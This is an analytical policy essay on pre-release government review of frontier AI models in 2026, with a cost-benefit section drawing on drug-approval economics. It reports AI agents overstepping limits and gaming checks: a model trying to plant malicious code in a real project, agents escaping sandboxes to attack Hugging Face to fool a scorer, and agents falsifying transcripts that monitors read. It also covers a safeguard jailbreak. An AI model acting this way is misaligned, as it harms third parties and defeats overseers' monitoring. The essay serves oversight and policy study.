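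A model might also behave worse in a test if it treats the people in it as imaginary, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In a British government test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

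These results make it hard to dismiss a failed test on the grounds that the model thought nobody real would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such misconduct as important evidence. This seems right, since a model that so easily concludes that people are imaginary could do the same in real use.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. To settle this, evaluators would need to vary the clues that suggest a test and measure how the behaviour changes, rather than repeat the same test. The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*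 also disagreed about whether evidence from "honeypots", scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, is meaningful at all.

### The model changes after release

Reviewers test one version of a model with one set of tools. The developer may later update it, connect it to email or payment systems, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Each change can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

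A safeguard can also pass a test before release but not be running when people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when filters meant to stop Anthropic's models helping with biological weapons did not run on these chats. A test before release could have found that the filters worked perfectly without revealing this gap.

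If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can correct such mistakes or withdraw the model. It can't do this once it has published the weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Reviewers therefore need to test an open-weight model as a hostile user could modify it, with the safeguards removed and some further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may offer some protection. UK AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning could undo it.

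Open-weight models also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model can protect the public. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a reviewer approves a closed model with a dangerous ability because its filters are good, open-weight models may offer a similar ability without filters within months.

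### Harm can come before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The company meant to keep the agents separate from one another and from the internet, but they got round both restrictions. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

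Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Six days is a short time for such a complicated incident, and they couldn't check everything in OpenAI's account.

The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule triggered by release would not have applied to it. OpenAI points out that the tests lacked the safeguards it uses in its products, and argues that those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring about released models, but it also means that a model can be more dangerous during internal use than after release.

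Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

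Government testing can cause harm too. The attempt to insert malicious code happened during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no real-world harm resulted.

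The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A binding review would probably require more tests of this kind, so a law would need to set security standards for the reviewers as well as the developers.

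### Earlier tests and safety cases

One way to address harm before release is to review a model before the developer's own staff start using it, as SAFE would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's existing review process for this stage. But even this may be too late. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May, two months before the attack. In late June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. An earlier review would have to cover how the developer contains and monitors a model during training, since there may be no finished model to test.

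Reviewers could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. It might cite capability tests as evidence that the model lacks the necessary skill. If a later version shows that skill in the tests, the developer must instead show that its safeguards would stop an attacker, which requires different evidence. With a safety case, a reviewer can see which test supports which claim, and what would have to change if a test turned out to be unreliable.

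Anthropic's August report has this structure. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from the problems it does know about. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety, but the argument about other precautions may still hold. The Next Web notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, so a developer writing a safety case may end up reporting more risk than before.

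A safety case still needs evidence. In its February report, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to reveal the models' limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a survey may be informative, but a regulator would have trouble checking it.

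Outside reviewers also need access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. A binding law could give reviewers the right to publish their conclusions and the wider access that FRONTIER provides.

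### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can learn more about rare failures by giving a model to a limited group before releasing it to everyone. Suppose the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A review with 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of revealing the failure, while a limited release with a million tasks would produce about ten cases. The developer could then fix the problem before a wider release. This works if the first failures are small and somebody notices them, but not if the first failure is a catastrophe. It also doesn't work for published weights, because one early user can pass them on to everyone.

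Monitoring can continue after full release and covers how people actually use the model. Often a second AI system reads the first one's actions and reasoning and blocks anything suspicious. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The July attack also showed that agents can falsify the records a monitor would read, as they had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

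### Flaws that testers found in time

Government tests have led developers to fix problems. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, British and American government teams attacked several versions of the filters that protect those models against misuse. They found ways past early versions, and Anthropic patched the weaknesses and redesigned part of its safeguards. The same year, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of someone's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, but the product was already public.

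The developers cooperated voluntarily in both cases, so these examples support government testing more directly than they support a power to block releases. Both cases also involved flaws that were fairly easy to confirm and fix. A tester can give the developer a working attack, and the developer can check that it no longer works after a fix. If a model tends to break rules when unsupervised, it is harder to confirm that the developer has fixed the problem, because the model may have learned only to behave well during tests.

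## What happened when governments began to review models before release?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and delayed the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 13 days, although Congress had passed no law on pre-release review. Officials negotiated with each company separately and published very little about what they wanted. China already had a formal system, under which a public AI service needs the government's approval in practice. The EU places duties on the developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require approval.

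### Voluntary testing from 2023 to May 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release. That October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026).

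Government testing continued after the change of president. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. This kind of cooperation led to the fixes to Anthropic's filters and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But the agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't make test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

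In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but gave it only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 5 May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the White House was considering a stronger arrangement, in which security agencies would get frontier models first.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives, Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). He cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive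 Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other organisations get the model.
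3. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

The order sets no limit on how long the third stage can last, so a developer that follows the process could wait well over 30 days before a public launch. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking wouldn't count as a covered frontier model.

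One clause of the order states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This only stops officials from using that section to create a licence. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and a third prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. The government could therefore restrict a model under another law without contradicting the order, and it did so ten days later.

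### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

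The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also says that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

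If that is right, the Amazon report was poor evidence for a ban. At the 1% risk in the earlier release example, blocking a model was justified only if the evidence was at least 2.4 times as likely to come from a harmful model as from a harmless one. For a result that nearly every model can produce, that ratio is close to one. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials may have had other evidence, though they published none.

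On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to identify a serious flaw in the old ones.

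Fable had also been through a voluntary review. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The review didn't prevent a ban three days after release. Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

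Anthropic said on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The ban may help explain why Anthropic's later draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a release.

### Was the ban lawful?

The letter relied on two provisions of export control law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other covers technology that might reach foreign military intelligence services. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why this use of the provisions was new.

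In the letter, the Commerce Department treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology, which it had never done before. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though the user never receives a copy. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advice published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the department seemed to assume in the letter. The provision on military intelligence covers only particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

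These are serious objections, though Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. Lutnick also withdrew the controls, so the restrictions that the company wanted a court to lift no longer apply.

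Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips to China. Secrecy makes some sense when a letter names a suspect foreign buyer, but it is harder to justify when the letter takes a product away from the public.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The White House offices for cyber policy and science policy asked it to start with a small group of approved partners instead. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

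About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. News of the administration's "green light" came on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The review lasted longer than this 13-day delay, because OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's models went offline.

OpenAI complied but argued publicly, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. By launch day its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more positive. He said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, as Smillie reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’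 during talks with U.S* (2026). Altman didn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether they were worth 13 days.

In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denies that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That was formally true of OpenAI, which had received a request and not an order, but few companies would treat such a request as optional. When OpenAI agreed to wait, its main rival's best model was offline because of a government letter, and Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

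### The August framework and the September accord

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it. Agencies have good reason to keep some of it secret, because a precise list of the hacking tasks that trigger a review could help developers train their models to perform just below the threshold. But officials could publish the deadlines, the name of the person who decides and the appeal process without revealing the tests.

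After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the administration turned to how companies control their systems. On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

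The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, they will set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
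- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That goal addresses the July break-in more directly than the June order does. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day. The scheme is therefore more like Illinois's yearly audits than pre-release review, though the Illinois audits are required by law.

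### Is this licensing without a law?

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, that officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have it. Congress never gave them this role, and they won't publish the rules. Conner thinks companies go along with it because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

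Conner accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to one president having this power without checks. The administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

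Conner's description is, if anything, too mild for Anthropic, because the June letter openly demanded a licence. It fits OpenAI less well. The company was cooperating before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear can't fully explain its behaviour. Conner also writes that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, and the ban seems to have followed a jailbreak report rather than a refusal to cooperate.

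The administration's case rests on national security. The person who told Axios about the GPT-5.6 request said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they would treat any model that capable the same way. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, when Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risks that the technology ends up in the wrong hands, which export controls are meant to prevent. But he also wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a standard so vague that it could justify holding back almost any model.

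Free-market groups had worried about this before the ban. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, warned in May that an official who stands between a company and its revenue can extract concessions. The official might first require a safeguard against cyber weapons, and later an explanation of why the model's output conflicts with federal policy. Loesel wanted to keep CAISI's voluntary testing and go no further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) also favoured voluntary testing and doubted that the president had the legal authority to make vetting compulsory.

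The events of June support their warning more than their remedy of keeping review voluntary. Anthropic made concessions to get Fable back, although the ones it has disclosed all concern security. It promised government testers earlier and wider access, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. But Anthropic was already taking part in voluntary testing when the ban came, and the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law for its authority. Keeping review voluntary doesn't limit the government's other powers. Congress would have to limit them, as the FRONTIER Act would by making the emergency orders it authorizes the only way to impose such a ban.

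### China and the European Union

In 2022, China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. Since 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public has also had to pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to Loesel, registration was meant to be a light requirement, but regulators started withholding it until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". They now have a veto over which AI services people in China can use and what content those services may produce.

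Loesel presents this history as a warning to Washington, and it does show how a registration rule can turn into a licence without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen in a country with independent courts and a free press, since the Chinese government censored the internet long before it registered any algorithms. China's 2023 rules apply only to services for the public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without this review, a gap that matters for frontier risks.

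Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the act's computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

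| | What must a developer do before release? | Does release need approval? | How can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service is for the public | Yes, in practice | By withholding registration |
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risks, and notify the Commission | No | By asking for a restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
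| United States | Nothing under federal law | No, officially | By using export controls or informal pressure |

In 2026, American developers had fewer formal duties than European law imposes, but they were less certain whether they could release a model. A company can read the AI Act and work out roughly what the Commission may do. Anthropic could not have known on 9 June that its customers would lose access to Fable by the end of the week because of a narrow jailbreak.

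### Speed, consistency and political misuse

| | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 unavailable to its first group of US partners | 12 June | 26 June, when the government approved access | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved companies | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

All three delays were shorter than the 30 days that the June order allows for government access alone, and much shorter than the 135 days that an order under the FRONTIER Act could keep a model off the market before renewal. Government review of a frontier model therefore doesn't have to take months. But cabinet members gave these cases their personal attention. Altman dealt with both Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would struggle to give that much attention to 20 releases a year.

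The reviews were also narrow. Public accounts of the talks over Fable and Mythos are almost entirely about whether a criminal or a foreign spy could use the models for hacking. Weeks after the controls ended, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in the British government's test, though nobody had jailbroken it. A review that looks only for misuse can miss this kind of danger.

The government acted quickly but inconsistently. It said Fable and GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, but it gave Anthropic a legal order without warning, while it made a request to OpenAI and negotiated. Timing explains some of the difference, because Fable was already public and a staged launch was no longer possible. But timing doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. In both cases, officials also acted before the NSA's threshold for a covered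 frontier model was due, so they were enforcing an unfinished standard.

Some people suspect that politics explains the harsher treatment of Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a "supply chain risk" in February. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. But OpenAI also had to wait, and the controls on Anthropic ended in less than three weeks, once it had added a safeguard. The evidence doesn't show that politics decided either case, but very little would have stopped an official who wanted to decide on political grounds, since the criteria were secret and the courts had a limited role.

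CAISI's technical staff might have been a check on this. But in November the Associated Press found that officials at the centre (by then renamed to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence") had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If the people who run the tests answer to the president's aides, a developer can't be sure that a bad result is based only on how its model performed. The government could ease this suspicion, without revealing how the classified tests work, by publishing when it received each model, when it responded and why it asked for any delay.

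## Would these rules slow beneficial innovation?

In the summer of 2026, government action kept two of the most capable American models from the public for two to three weeks each. Opponents of licensing and compulsory insurance think a permanent system would do far more harm than those delays did, and that most people would never notice it.

Suppose a new model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year. If a review delays the model, and therefore the treatment, by two months, 2,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can name them, and their families never learn that the review played a part. But if the reviewer approves a model that then helps someone attack a hospital, the victims are on the news and Congress holds hearings. Officials get blamed for wrongly approving a model and hardly ever for wrongly blocking one, so they have a personal reason to be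 too cautious.

A review also costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Four reviews a year at $5 million each would take 4% of a company's revenue if it brings in $500 million, but only 0.04% if it brings in $50 billion. Large companies may welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals more. Developers abroad can also keep releasing models, so Americans could lose the benefits of a new ability without gaining much protection from its dangers.

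The strength of this objection depends on how long reviews take, how much people lose by waiting and how many dangerous models the reviewers catch. Nobody has good figures for AI yet, but economists have studied the approval of medicines for more than 50 years.

### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, a company could sell a new medicine unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found within 180 days that the company hadn't shown it was safe. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of that year removed the deadline, required the FDA to find a drug safe and effective before anyone could sell it, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. Public alarm over thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, helped the law pass, although the FDA had kept that drug off the American market under the old rules.

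The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs that contained a chemical nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

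Fewer drugs would have been a good result if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman therefore compared the benefits patients lost by going without effective drugs with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The losses were much larger, and the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. He reached the same conclusion when he judged the drugs by expert ratings instead of market demand.

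According to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, he also estimated that the law cost $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, and found that it didn't reduce the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective. If that is right, the FDA was blocking good and bad drugs at about the same rate, so its review kept useful drugs from patients without making the approved ones more likely to work.

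Economists soon argued about the estimate, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. One weakness is that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model treats this as a temporary dip, but he predicted the recovery from only 15 years of data. If the number had stayed at 27, the law would have reduced the number of new drugs by about 11 a year, not 25.

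A comparison with Britain suggests that the effect was still large. For every 100 new drugs that British companies introduced, American companies introduced 113 in 1960–61 and 52 in 1966–71, a fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later period. The comparison is better evidence than the model alone because it accounts for anything that made drug research harder in both countries.

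The missing drugs are harder to value. Sales show what a drug is worth only if doctors can tell whether it works, and Senator Estes Kefauver proposed the law because he thought they often couldn't. The 1973 paper also leaves out drug safety, the benefit that matters most for a comparison with AI.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues more broadly that the agency does more harm than good. Besides the change in 1962, it compares the United States with other countries, and drugs' approved uses with "off-label" uses, where doctors prescribe a drug for something other than what the FDA approved it for. Off-label prescribing suggests that doctors can manage without official proof that a drug works for each use. But those drugs have already passed a safety review, so it provides little evidence about what would happen without one.

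The drug evidence applies only partly to AI, because under the bills before Congress, reviewers would look for serious dangers, and developers would not have to prove in a large trial that their models were useful. The nearest equivalent is the FDA's safety check before 1962, when companies were introducing about 40 new chemicals a year. However, an AI review with no deadline would share one of the most worrying features of the FDA's system after 1962.

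### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency agreed to targets of 12 months for most decisions and six months for urgent ones. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

Safety didn't get much worse overall. The auditors found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.5% of the drugs approved in the eight years after the change, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that were later withdrawn.

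The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs may have caused some mistakes. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The number of withdrawals was small, and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, it is plausible that some officials rushed decisions to meet a deadline.

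A more recent study, *Peltzman Revisited*, looks at two other cases in which the FDA made entry easier. After the fee programme for generic drugs changed in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies reduce the reward for inventing a drug, but the gain to consumers was larger. The study also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

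Experience since 1992 suggests that a shortage of reviewers caused much of the earlier delay, which fees later reduced. An AI licensing regime could cause similar delays unless CAISI were much larger.

### How much proof is enough?

Even a fast reviewer has to decide how much evidence to require. American drug trials usually allow at most a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) that medicine took this convention from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences.

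They calculated a separate threshold for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They used data on how much harm each disease does to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects and from rejecting a useful one. They also counted the patients who get an ineffective treatment during the trial. They then chose the trial size and threshold that minimized the total expected harm.

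| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Useless drugs that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 279 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 166 |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | 81 |
| Usual standard for any disease | 2.5% | 25 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 12 |

Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a useless drug and a lot to lose if the FDA rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best approval threshold is stricter than the usual one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) is a later version of this analysis, with a third author added.

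It is therefore a mistake to call the FDA too strict or too lenient in general, and a single standard for every frontier model would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A model that is very good at biology might be worth giving to hospital researchers on much weaker evidence of safety than a public release would need. But a cancer patient takes most of a drug's risk personally and can agree to it, whereas third-party harm from AI falls on people who may get nothing in return, so a developer can't justify a lenient standard just by showing that its customers want the model.

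### Apps and medical devices

Data protection law is a closer comparison because it affects software. In a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led about a third of existing apps to leave the store. In the months after it took effect in 2018, the number of new apps fell by half. The researchers estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

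The GDPR study is good evidence that a rule can do real but unseen harm. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some of the apps that developers never made would probably have become popular. But the study doesn't put a value on the privacy that people gained, and the GDPR applied to almost everyone who handled personal data, including hobbyists. A law that covers a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue wouldn't have the same effect on new entrants.

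Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later companies. The extra wait had little to do with how new the technology was. It shrank considerably once the FDA published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they couldn't afford the wait.

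Every frontier developer is in the same position as that first company. Officials could shorten the wait by publishing their standards early, which the US government had not done when it delayed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### What would a two-month review cost?

The release in the earlier example would bring $12 billion of benefits. If a better model replaces it after six months, that is $2 billion a month, so a two-month review costs $4 billion. Suppose reviewers catch half of the dangerous models and stop each one from doing any harm. The review is then worth its cost if

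half × (chance that the model is dangerous) × (harm) > $4 billion.

The chance has to be greater than 8% for a harm of $100 billion, and greater than 0.8% for a harm of $1 trillion. The table gives the break-even chance for other delays and harms.

| Length of review | Cost of delay | $100 billion harm | $500 billion harm | $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | $1 billion | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
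| Two months | $4 billion | 8% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Six months | $12 billion | 24% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

In the earlier example, the model had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The review would prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average, which would justify a delay of up to about five weeks. On these assumptions, the delays of 13 and 19 days in 2026 would have cost about $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion.

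The calculation leaves out several things that would make a review look worse:

- Reviewers will also block some harmless models. If they wrongly block 5% of them, at a cost of $12 billion each, the 8% figure rises to about 9%.
- Another developer may release a similar model soon afterwards. If half of the harm would happen anyway, the break-even chance doubles to 16%.
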